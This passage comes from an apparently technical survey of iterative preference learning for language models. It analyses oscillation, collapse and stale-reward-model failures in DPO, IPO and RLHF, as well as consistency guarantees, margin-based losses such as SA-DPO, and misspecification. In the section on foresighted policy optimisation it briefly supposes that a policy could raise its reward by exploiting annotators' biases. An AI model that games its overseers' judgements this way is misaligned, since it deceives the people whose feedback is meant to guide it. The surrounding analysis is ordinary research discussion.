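Unlike a score, which depends only on the response, this win rate also depends on what μ produces. When the policy generates its own data, each update therefore changes what the next update maximises.

Two numbers describe the loop. λ is the share of each batch that comes from the current policy, and the rest comes from a fixed source μ₀. κ is how closely the reference follows the current policy. Round t uses

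$$\mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\mu_0, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\kappa}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\kappa}\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\mu_t)\big)$$

Fully on-policy training with a fixed reference has λ = 1 and κ = 0. If each policy becomes the next reference, as in *TPMM-DPO*, κ = 1. INPO's update has the same form, with λ = 1, the step size s in place of η, and κ = 1 − sβ.

### Preferences that form a cycle

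Suppose three responses form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which the favoured response in each pair wins with probability ½ + a. The original reference and μ₀ are both uniform. If the policy is also uniform, every response beats it half the time and the update changes nothing. But real training never starts or stays exactly at the uniform policy, so the outcome depends on whether a small deviation grows.

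Let δ_t be the vector of deviations from one third, and let A be the matrix of win probabilities minus ½. To a first approximation,

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Big(\kappa I + \frac{\eta\lambda}{3}A\Big)\,\delta_t$$

The κ term keeps part of the old deviation. The A term moves probability towards whichever response beats the one that is currently too common. This turns the deviation by a right angle instead of shrinking it. Together, the two terms multiply its size in each round by

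$$\rho = \sqrt{\kappa^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}$$

If ρ is above 1, the policy oscillates and never settles. Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop converges from any starting policy if κ + ηλ‖A‖/2 is below 1, where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector (√3·a for this cycle). With a = 0.3, so that the favoured response wins 80% of the time, and κ = 0.45, convergence is certain for ηλ below about 2.1, and oscillation sets in above about 5.2:

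| ηλ | ρ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | Converges from any start |
| 4 | 0.83 | Small deviations die out, but there is no guarantee from a distant start |
| 8 | 1.46 | Oscillates |

In an example with ηλ = 8 and fully on-policy data, the policy starts with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% on three responses. After eight rounds, one response has a probability of 76%, and the most probable response has changed five times.

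With fully on-policy data, the two limits correspond to β above 0.47 and β below 0.19. At β = 0.1, taking half of each batch from the fixed source would cut ηλ from 10 to 5, just below where oscillation begins. The three annotators in the earlier example have a weaker cycle, with a = 1/6. With a fixed reference, β = 0.1 and on-policy data, ρ is 0.96, so the swings described there die out slowly. At β = 0.09, ρ would be 1.07.

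DPO is more sensitive than IPO because it turns win rates into score gaps by inverting the logistic function, which makes small changes near a 50% win rate four times as large. Its oscillation threshold is therefore a quarter of IPO's, or ηλ of about 1.3 in the same example. With fully on-policy data, any β below about 0.78 is too small. The β of 0.05 in Huang and colleagues' experiment would be far into the unstable range if preferences contained such a cycle.

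The convergence guarantees are much more conservative than the oscillation thresholds. For IPO with K responses, Chen and colleagues show that ‖A‖ is at most (K − 1)/2. With 100 responses and a fixed reference, that bound guarantees convergence only for ηλ below 0.04. ‖A‖ is also large when preferences are strong but contain no cycle. For DPO with three responses, κ = 0.45 and half the data from a uniform source, convergence is guaranteed only for ηλ below 0.004. These conditions show which direction to adjust each control, but they don't give usable settings.

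### Collapse onto one response

A training loop can also optimise too far when preferences are strongly transitive. Chen and colleagues use this term when responses can be ranked so that a response's win rate never falls as its opponent moves down the ranking. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition.

Two responses are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose one wins 60% of comparisons with the other. Its win rate against μ is then 0.1 higher than the other's, whatever μ is. At β = 0.1, each round of IPO therefore adds 1 to its log-odds, on top of the log-odds in the reference. If the original reference is uniform, the log-odds L follow

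$$L_{t+1} = \kappa L_t + 1$$

which settles at 1/(1 − κ) when κ is below 1:

| κ | Final log-odds | Final probability of the favoured response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 100% |

The final policy is the one a single round would produce with a penalty of β(1 − κ), so a developer who sets β to 0.1 and κ to 0.9 is in effect training with β = 0.01.

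Chen and colleagues prove the general version. At κ = 1, all the probability eventually goes to the top-ranked response. When κ is below 1, every response keeps some probability, but the top-ranked response's share can get arbitrarily close to 1. A more diverse original reference doesn't prevent this, because its influence becomes small compared with the accumulated preference.

They say ηλ/(1 − κ) controls collapse, but the role of λ is doubtful. In the two-response example, λ has no effect, and a loop with κ = 1 would collapse even on entirely offline data. Their lower bound on the top response's probability contains the factor λ(1 − λ), so it weakens rather than strengthens as λ approaches 1. With more responses, on-policy data can widen the gaps between the best ones, but the moving reference causes most of the collapse. For cycles, by contrast, λ matters as much as η.

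### Tests on rated responses

To see whether these patterns occur outside constructed examples, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the logistic function to convert the difference in ratings into a win probability. This produced 118 sets of preferences with a cycle and 4,924 strongly transitive sets, and they left out the rest.

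They then applied the update formula to each set for 3,000 rounds. On the cyclic sets, the average size of the oscillations increased with κ and with ηλ, though it varied widely from set to set. On the transitive sets, raising either κ or ηλ pushed the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, close to zero.

These tests used no language model. The cycles also come from how the researchers built the preferences. One response might win on verbosity and lose on correctness, but a person weighing all five attributes could still rank the four responses consistently. Even with this method, only 1.6% of the prompts produced a cycle. The aggregate tests varied η but kept λ at 0.5, so their results show the effect of a weaker penalty but not of more on-policy data.

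### Reward models that go out of date

So far we have assumed that the learner has access to exact win rates. In practice, a reward model often replaces the annotators, and its errors also affect the training loop. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that these errors can remain even with unlimited labels.

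The problem arises when the reward model is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere. Suppose a short answer scores 0, a medium one 1 and a long one 0, but the reward model can only add a fixed number of points, c, for each step up in length. The reference policy gives short and medium answers about half the time each, and a long one once in 1,000. Nearly every informative pair compares short with medium, so training sets c to about 1, and the model predicts a score of 2 for long answers. At β = 0.1, the trained policy gives long answers about 97% of the time. The average true score falls from 0.5 to about 0.03.

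For the new policy, the best value of c is −1, because nearly all its informative pairs compare medium with long. More labels from the old policy would never bring the fit to this value, so the original fit is an inconsistent estimate of the best reward model for the new policy. If the reward model could give each length its own score, the old policy's data would eventually be enough, since they contain a few long answers.

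Importance weighting corrects the mismatch without new labels. It counts each old pair according to how much likelier the current policy π is to produce it:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The label needs no correction, because an annotator's choice between two given texts does not depend on which policy wrote them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with these weights approaches the best reward model for the current policy as the number of labels N grows. For ordinary parametric models, the error is at most proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight. In the example, only about 10 in 10,000 old pairs compare medium with long, and the new fit would depend almost entirely on those few pairs.

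The weights vary enormously for long texts, so off-policy corrected reward modelling flattens them by raising each to the power 0.001. Even a weight of e⁵⁰ becomes about 1.05, so the weighted data stays very close to the original data. The procedure trains the policy on 100,000 samples, refits the reward model with the flattened weights, makes the current policy the new reference, and repeats.

On the Reddit summarisation task, with a larger reward model in place of human annotators, the procedure raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.9% under PPO to 73.6% after three stages. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the rise was from 64.9% to 79.8%. An ablation on the smaller model suggests that the weights were not the main reason:

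| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the reference moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full procedure, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full procedure, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference alone gave most of the two-stage gain. The further 1.1 points come from single runs, and the two-stage procedure varied by about 3 points between runs in the main experiment. Lowering β alone also improved PPO, but by less than the full procedure did.

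The most effective ingredient was therefore a reference that follows the policy completely (κ = 1), which Chen and colleagues identify as the most dangerous setting. The results are compatible because moving the reference over two or three stages weakens a penalty that may have been too strong, whereas collapse occurs if the stages continue.

### When the reward model learns from the policy's outputs

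Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses achieves what perfect weights would, without depending on a handful of old pairs, but it may not solve the problem. In the example, new labels on medium and long answers correctly give c = −1. But the reward model then predicts 0 for short answers, −1 for medium and −2 for long. With the original reference and β = 0.1, the next policy almost always gives short answers, which are just as bad as long ones. Labels on its responses bring c back to 1, and the policy returns to long answers. The policy keeps alternating between short and long answers and missing the medium ones that people prefer, even though the reward model fits the latest comparisons well every time.

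Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace this kind of failure to a missing term in the policy's gradient. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) the reward model's parameters after retraining on that policy's responses. If J is the usual objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, then its full derivative is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J\big(\theta,\varphi^*(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\varphi}\,\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\theta}$$

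Standard methods such as PPO use only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second describes how today's responses change tomorrow's reward model, and how that changes the reward. The paper shows that including it amounts to ordinary training with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, I(y)\big\rangle$$

I(y) is the change in the reward model's parameters from giving the response y slightly more weight in retraining. The vector ḡ is the direction in which changing those parameters would most increase the policy's average reward. Their inner product is positive if training on y would raise that average and negative if it would lower it.

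Without this term, the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, because the reward alone cannot separate real quality from error. Retraining the reward model on those responses may correct the error there, but a model of limited capacity can become less accurate elsewhere, and the policy then moves to the next overrated region. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

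Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), restores the missing term. The exact version requires inverting a matrix as large as the reward model's parameter count squared, so they approximate it by asking how one training step on a response would change that response's own reward. If the reward model learns from direct ratings with a squared loss, the corrected reward is

$$r(y) - \tau\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\varphi r(y)\big\|^2$$

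where U(y) is the true score and τ sets the strength of the correction. In the example with c = 1, the long answer has a predicted score of 2, a true score of 0 and a squared gradient of 4. With τ = 0.2, its corrected reward is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The medium answer has no error and keeps its reward of 1, so the policy now prefers it.

A developer who knew U would not need a reward model, so a second version of FPO estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered a response's reward, the earlier model had probably overrated that response. For comparisons, the method uses the change in the predicted score difference from one version of the reward model to the next.

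The exact term favours any response that would raise the policy's future reward, which protects people's interests only if retraining makes the reward model more accurate. If annotators are biased, a foresighted policy could gain by exploiting their bias. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss has a single, well-defined minimum. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption in a small neural network and found that it failed at all 81 checkpoints, although the approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact formula at most of them.

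### The Llama experiment

The test on a language model used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight short responses to a prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest reward, with or without the FPO correction. They then updated the last layer of a separate reward model, using comparisons labelled by a frozen Llama model. Afterwards another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models into repeating common falsehoods:

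| Comparison with standard training | FPO wins | FPO losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the annotator's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with estimated errors | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain is hard to interpret because that version used the annotator to choose responses, while standard training used only the reward model's scores. The annotator was also a frozen copy of the starting model, and it scored each response by the probability it assigned to the text. Correcting towards its preferences therefore keeps the policy close to the starting model, much as a stronger KL penalty would. The experiment has no comparison that separates the two explanations.

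A developer could use only the version with estimated errors. Its estimates had the right sign about 93% of the time, but its advantage in the final comparison was small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.057 in a two-sided one. The p-value also reflects only variation between questions, because the researchers trained each model once. All three models were about 49% accurate on a broad knowledge test.

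### When concentration is the goal, and what labels can correct

The behaviour that Chen and colleagues call collapse may be successful training when a developer wants nearly all the probability on the best response, as with a mathematics problem that has one right answer. Under strongly transitive preferences, the loop does favour the response that annotators rank first. Chen and colleagues also show that data skewed towards good responses can help IPO identify the winner.

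Concentration is less welcome when the favoured response wins only 60% of comparisons, since the other 40% of judgements have almost no effect on what users see. It also removes the evidence that could reverse it. In the two-response example with κ = 0.9, a batch of 10,000 on-policy pairs would contain, on average, about one pair comparing the two responses. If the early labels were wrong, or if people's preferences changed, later batches could hardly correct the policy. A developer who wants a concentrated policy can explicitly choose a smaller β and check the result, whereas a moving reference lowers the effective penalty a little more in every round.

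Fresh labels help with some of these failures more than others. They cannot stop the oscillation in a preference cycle, because that analysis already gives the learner every win rate. They can help when the reward model causes the failure, provided it can make use of them. In a simulation with a known true score, Gauthier and colleagues found that standard training ended far from the best response when the reward model had two layers of 32 units and kept only the latest 50 examples. The problem largely disappeared with two layers of 256 units. Keeping every past example also let the small model's policy approach the best response, but keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help.

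Both remedies are simpler than FPO, and the length example suggests why they work. A reward model with a separate score for each length would learn all three scores correctly. If the model could learn only c but kept the comparisons from every round, c would no longer swing between 1 and −1. The policy would then stay closer to the reference, which at least gives the medium answer half the time.

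If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reference stays fixed, iterative DPO hardly needs further controls. Its optimum is then the same for any data that cover every response, so changing the policy does not change the optimum. Only estimation errors carry over from one round to the next, and these shrink if the batches are large enough.

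## What consistency proofs for offline losses establish

The argument that a fixed reference keeps iterative DPO stable assumes that minimising the loss gives the right policy. Consistency proofs are meant to justify that assumption, but "consistency" can refer to several different guarantees, and a method can have one without the others. Some proofs show that a low loss means few pairs are ranked in the wrong order. Others show that training recovers the KL-regularised optimum, or that the trained model reproduces the mix of responses people approve of.

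### Misranked pairs and the loss that stands in for them

For a labelled pair, let h be the winner's log-ratio log(π/π_ref) minus the loser's. In the worked DPO example, h was 3. The policy ranks the pair correctly if h is positive. The target error is the share of pairs it misranks, counting ties as errors, and the surrogate risk is its average DPO loss:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\pi) = P(h \le 0), \qquad \mathrm{Loss}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-\beta h})\big]$$

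Training directly on the error is impractical because the error is flat except for a jump at h = 0, so its gradient gives no direction. Minimising it exactly is also computationally intractable for many model classes, as Zhong notes in a doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025). The DPO loss is smooth, but it can barely change while the error changes completely. At β = 0.1, raising h from −0.01 to 0.01 on every pair lowers the loss only from 0.6936 to 0.6926, but the policy goes from misranking every pair to ranking every pair correctly.

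Classical consistency concerns a learner that can choose any function. If a share p of annotators prefer y to y′, the expected loss on that pair is lowest when β times the difference in log-ratios is log(p/(1 − p)), which is positive exactly when p is above ½. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, such a learner would therefore rank every pair as the majority does.

The classical consistency result may not hold for a language model, which cannot represent every function. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) gives an example from multiclass classification. Cross-entropy, the standard loss there, is consistent over all functions but not over linear ones. The Crammer–Singer loss is inconsistent over all functions, but minimising it gives the right answer within a restricted class that contains an error-free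 model.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether preference losses are consistent for the restricted classes that neural networks form. They look for a bound of the following kind, where a star marks the lowest value that any model in the class reaches:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\pi) - \mathrm{Err}^* + M_{\mathrm{Err}} \;\le\; G\big(\mathrm{Loss}(\pi) - \mathrm{Loss}^* + M_{\mathrm{Loss}}\big)$$

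The upper bound on the excess error is G applied to the excess loss, where G is an increasing function with G(0) = 0. If G is linear, halving the excess loss halves the bound. For the logistic loss in ordinary classification, Zhong's thesis gives a square root, so halving the bound requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter of its value.

The two M terms are minimisability gaps. Each is the lowest average that a single model can reach across all pairs, minus the average of the lowest values reachable on each pair separately. In the paper–rock–scissors cycle, a model fitted to any one pair could give the majority preference a probability of two-thirds, for a loss of 0.637. But the best single model for all three pairs predicts a tie on each, for a loss of 0.693 and a gap of 0.057. The lowest error on each pair alone is 33%, but any ranking gets at least one majority wrong, so its average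 error is at least 44%. A gap in the loss weakens the guarantee because the right-hand side stays positive even after perfect training. Mohri and Zhong show that this gap vanishes if Bradley–Terry holds and the class contains the true score.

### A nearly minimal loss with the wrong ranking

Their main negative result is that no useful G exists under three conditions. The class must contain a model that scores all responses equally, it must be able to rank any given pair either way, and for any ε, however small, there must be some pair whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. They call the last condition equicontinuity, in a weaker sense than usual, and have near-synonymous responses in mind. The proof takes a few steps:

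1. Pick a pair whose scores every model places within ε of each other.
2. Let the data consist of this pair alone, with the same response always winning. With only one pair, both minimisability gaps are zero.
3. Some model ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest error in the class is 0. Its h is still below ε, so its loss is at least log(1 + e^(−βε)).
4. The model that scores everything equally has h = 0. Its error is 100% and its loss is log 2.
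5. These losses differ by at most βε/2, which is 0.0005 at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.
6. Repeat with pairs that have ever smaller ε. The excess loss goes to zero while the excess error stays at 100%.

Any G that is continuous at zero must therefore be at least 1 everywhere. The bound is then trivial, because no model's excess error can exceed 100%. In DPO, the model that scores everything equally is the reference policy, where training starts. The result holds however ties are counted, because a model that ranks the pair slightly wrong has a loss at most βε above the best.

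The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. That is true of the excess loss but not of the loss itself. A misranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.693, so the error cannot exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. A policy with an average loss of 0.07 therefore misranks at most about 10% of pairs. This bound becomes weak when annotators disagree. If one response wins 80% of the time in every pair, no policy can have a loss below 0.50, and the bound allows an error of 72%, although the lowest possible error is 20%.

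It is also doubtful that language models meet the negative theorem's conditions. If a class contains a model that separates two responses by 0.01 and allows scores to be multiplied by 1,000, it also contains a model that separates them by 10. The theorem can therefore apply only to classes that limit the size of score differences, whereas Mohri and Zhong assume unlimited scaling in some of their positive results. In addition, if text has a maximum length, there are finitely many pairs, so ε cannot fall below its value for the hardest pair. That value may still be so small that the guarantee is very weak.

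Finally, the theorem concerns the worst possible distribution. If near-ties make up 2% of a dataset, misranking all of them adds at most two percentage points to the error. Misranking hardly matters when two responses mean the same thing, but it is serious when they look alike and differ in one important word, such as advice that a drug is or is not safe with alcohol.

### What a margin guarantees

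A margin rules out near-ties. Suppose every model in the class separates every pair by at least γ, in whichever direction, and some models reach exactly γ each way. Take a pair on which a share p > ½ of annotators agree. Ranking it wrongly adds 2p − 1 to the expected error. With the margin in force, it also adds at least

$$(2p-1)\Big[\log(1+e^{\beta\gamma}) - \log(1+e^{-\beta\gamma})\Big] = (2p-1)\,\beta\gamma$$

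to the expected loss. Averaging over pairs gives a linear bound:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\pi) - \mathrm{Err}^* + M_{\mathrm{Err}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\big(\mathrm{Loss}(\pi) - \mathrm{Loss}^* + M_{\mathrm{Loss}}\big)$$

At β = 0.1 and γ = 2, the factor is 5. If the gaps are zero, a policy whose loss is within 0.01 of the best in the class has a misranking rate at most five percentage points higher than the best one's. At β = 0.01, the factor is 50.

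A margin of 2 means training must change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at least 7.4, even if they are paraphrases. With ten responses to a prompt, the highest and lowest scores would have to differ by at least 18. The reference policy has h = 0 everywhere, so it isn't in the class, and DPO would start outside it.

Mohri and Zhong point out a more basic obstacle. Suppose people prefer the short answer when a prompt asks for a summary and the long one when it asks for detail. To keep the required margin, the score difference between the two answers must be at least 2 for one prompt and at most −2 for the other. If the model's score is a continuous function of the prompt's representation, and one can move gradually between the two prompts, the difference must pass through zero on the way. A continuous network therefore cannot keep the margin everywhere and also change its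 preference with the prompt. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies only to models that rank responses the same way for every prompt, or to discontinuous models such as decision trees.

They also give a result for ordinary DPO that needs no imposed margin. It assumes a finite set of pairs, labels that never conflict, and a model that can rank all the pairs correctly and scale up its logits, the raw numbers from which it computes probabilities. Scaling up the logits makes every h arbitrarily large, and the ranking error reaches zero as the loss goes to zero.

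By the simple inequality, misranking even one of 1,000 equally common pairs adds at least 0.693/1,000 to the average loss, so a loss below about 0.0007 means that every pair is ranked correctly. But reaching that loss at β = 0.1 with the same h on every pair takes an h of about 73, which changes the odds between winner and loser by a factor of more than 10³¹. At a loss low enough to guarantee the ranking of the training pairs, the KL penalty therefore no longer controls the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent this overfitting.

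### Moving the margin into the loss

Since a hard margin is impractical, Mohri and Zhong put it into the loss, replacing h with h − γ. A correctly ranked pair now keeps a sizeable loss until h is well above γ. For every model in any class,

$$\mathrm{Err}(\pi) - \mathrm{Err}^* + M_{\mathrm{Err}} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Loss}_\gamma(\pi) - \mathrm{Loss}_\gamma^* + M_\gamma}{\log(1+e^{\beta\gamma})} + A_\gamma$$

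Dropping the hard constraint introduces an approximation gap, A_γ. It equals the average of the lowest shifted loss reachable on each pair, divided by log(1 + e^(βγ)), minus the average of the lowest errors. The gap is zero only if the data has no label noise and models can comfortably meet the margin.

In realistic settings, this gap can make up most of the bound. With β = 0.1 and γ = 2, the gap is 69 percentage points if labels never conflict but no model can separate two responses by more than 5. If instead 80% of annotators agree on every pair, the gap is 51 points even for a model that can represent any function. For the near-tied pair in the negative theorem, the gap is 99.9 points, so the bound remains nearly vacuous and the shifted loss does not repair that example.

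The paper calls a margin necessary for consistency, but these theorems do not establish that. The shifted bound also holds at γ = 0, where the factor in front of the excess loss is 1.44 instead of 1.25, and the finite-data result shows that unshifted DPO ranks every pair correctly. The theorems do establish that some condition must exclude near-ties and that a margin is one way to do so.

The size of the gap depends on the shape of the loss. Mohri and Zhong compare hinge losses, which are zero above a fixed threshold and grow as a power of the shortfall below it. If scores can differ by at most K = 1 and the margin is 3, their formula gives a gap on noise-free pairs of 75% for a linear hinge, 56% for a squared one and 42% for a cubic one. The logistic loss grows linearly for badly misranked pairs, so it also does poorly on this measure. Losses that level off for such pairs do even worse at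 large margins, although practitioners value them because they tolerate mislabelled data.

In a test on human comparisons from Anthropic, with a margin of 1 and a small set of trainable weights, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic loss. Human judgements conflict too often for 99.7% to be plausible on unseen pairs, so these accuracies more likely measure how well each loss fits its training labels.

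### SA-DPO: a margin that depends on meaning

A uniform margin forces a model to separate paraphrases as widely as contradictory answers. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the margin proportional to the distance in meaning:

$$\ell_{\text{SA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h - \tau\,\mathrm{dist}(y_w, y_l)\big)$$

In the experiments, the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent meaning. For code, the suggested distance is the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other. The scale τ was about 3.4, so a pair at distance 0.05 had a margin of 0.17 and a pair at distance 0.4 had one of 1.36. If βh = 1 for both, their gradient weights are 0.30 and 0.59, compared with 0.27 under DPO. Training therefore keeps pushing the dissimilar pair apart for longer. However, embeddings may place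 "safe" and "not safe" close together, and SA-DPO would then set a small margin for a pair that is most important to separate.

The corresponding theorem divides each pair's loss by the smallest value it can take when the pair is misranked. The SA-DPO loss above leaves out this weighting, so the guarantee covers a slightly different loss from the one used in the experiments.

All the experiments used fixed datasets. The researchers trained adapters, small sets of added weights, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with UltraFeedback data and on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with another public dataset. They compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs. "Similar" and "dissimilar" pairs lie on either side of the median distance:

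| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dissimilar | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama, similar | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen, dissimilar | 77.4 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen, similar | 72.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

The gains are mostly small but larger than the variation between runs. The researchers also had both Qwen models answer 200 conversational prompts and used PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, to judge the answers. SA-DPO won 58.5% of its comparisons with DPO (95% interval about 52% to 65%). They did not compare SA-DPO's whole responses with those of a model trained with a fixed margin, so the win rate does not show that adapting the margin to meaning caused the improvement.

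A smaller experiment counts against the paper's explanation. On 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 and SA-DPO reached 0.003. The paper attributes the lower loss to relaxing the margin, but standard DPO has no margin to relax, and SA-DPO can only add one. SA-DPO also separated the paired responses more, with an average score difference of 6.3, compared with 1.7 under DPO.

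### Ranking pairs and producing good responses

Even if a model ranks responses perfectly, we can infer little about what it will write. In the earlier example with responses y₁, y₂ and y₃, all three policies in the table rank y₁ above y₂, the only comparison in the data, so their ranking error is zero, but their values range from 0.21 to 2.07. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects more generally that accuracy on stored pairs doesn't account for how likely the model is to produce those responses, and cites evidence that this accuracy correlates little with win rate.

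A pair can also be ranked either by h, as Mohri and Zhong do, or by the model's own probabilities, and the two rankings can disagree. Suppose the reference gives the winner a log-probability of −50 and the loser −44, and training changes these to −47 and −45. Then h = 4, so the pair is correctly ranked by h, but the model is still about seven times as likely to generate the loser as the winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) distinguishes the two measures and calls the second "ranking accuracy". It uses ranking accuracy to study how the algorithms work, not to measure quality.

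A reward model may only need to rank responses correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls this goal order consistency and argues that it may be easier to reach than accurate win probabilities. A correct ranking is enough for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Training a KL-regularised policy also requires the size of the reward difference between two responses, because it determines how far training should change the odds between them.

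### When the policy class cannot express the optimum

DPO is consistent, in the sense that it recovers the KL-regularised optimum, if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data cover every response, and the policy class contains the optimum. The last condition is the most likely to fail, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then picks the policy whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If no policy in the class can match all the win rates, the policy DPO picks depends on which pairs were collected.

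Their example has three responses with scores 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It cannot raise the probability of y₂ relative to y₃ without lowering that of y₁. Their proof takes β to be large, but the problem already appears at β = 1 with unlimited labels and exact minimisation:

| Policy | y₁ (score 1) | y₂ (score 2) | y₃ (score 0) | Expected score | Value |
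|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of pairs compare y₁ with y₃ | 54% | 16% | 30% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best policy in the class | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

With the skewed data, in which the other two comparisons make up 5% each, DPO halves the probability of the best response and produces a policy worse than the reference. This policy still ranks 90% of the pairs in the data correctly, which is the best any policy in the class can do. Minimising a loss with a perfect consistency guarantee for ranking would give the same policy. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would find the policy in the last row, because it optimises the value directly.

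The reference gives each response a third of the time, so poor coverage does not explain the failure. The example is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, which requires accurate implied scores as well as global coverage. However, the example depends on skewed data. If the pairs were drawn from the reference policy, they would be equally common, and DPO would improve on the reference but still miss the best policy in the class.

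The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to each response's implied score during training and discards it afterwards. A constraint limits δ to score changes that would not affect the RLHF solution, at least for small departures from the reference policy. In the example, δ must add the same amount to y₁ and y₂. The true scores then split exactly into a part the policy can express, −½ for y₁ and ½ for y₂, and an addition of 1.5 to both. AuxDPO therefore reaches θ = −½ for any mix of pairs, with a value of 1.12. The best policy has θ close to −1. AuxDPO gives a different answer because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large.

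With billions of parameters and tens of thousands of responses, the constraint will usually permit only δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. The implementation therefore penalises violations batch by batch and keeps δ from shrinking to zero. After training on UltraFeedback, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either kind of training. The improvement in the model's answers is large, but it doesn't establish that the theoretical mechanism caused it.

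*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class doesn't contain the optimal policy, RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, DPO has the advantage. If both are too limited, either method can do better. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, freezing half of the policy's layers favoured RLHF, and weakening the reward model favoured DPO.

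They also explain why the policy is more likely than the reward model to fall short. A reward model only has to score a finished text, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities must reflect how good the likely continuations are. This depends on the reference model as well as on people's preferences, so a simple score can require a complicated policy. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the score of the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, reward learning can reach a squared error of order k log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least of order d/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, these are 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The comparison somewhat favours reward learning, because its estimator assumes that few features matter.

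### Reproducing the responses people approve of

Density-ratio methods drop the Bradley–Terry assumption and learn from single responses marked as good or bad. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) proved that their method, DDRO, converges to the distribution of approved responses as the amount of data grows, whatever structure the preferences have.

This target differs from the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, and people approve of the first 90% of the time and the second 30%. The first then makes up 75% of approved responses and the second 25%, so a consistent method trains the model to give them in those proportions. With a weak KL penalty and scores that favour the first response, RLHF would give it almost every time. A developer who wants the best answer rather than a typical acceptable one would not want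 DDRO's limit.

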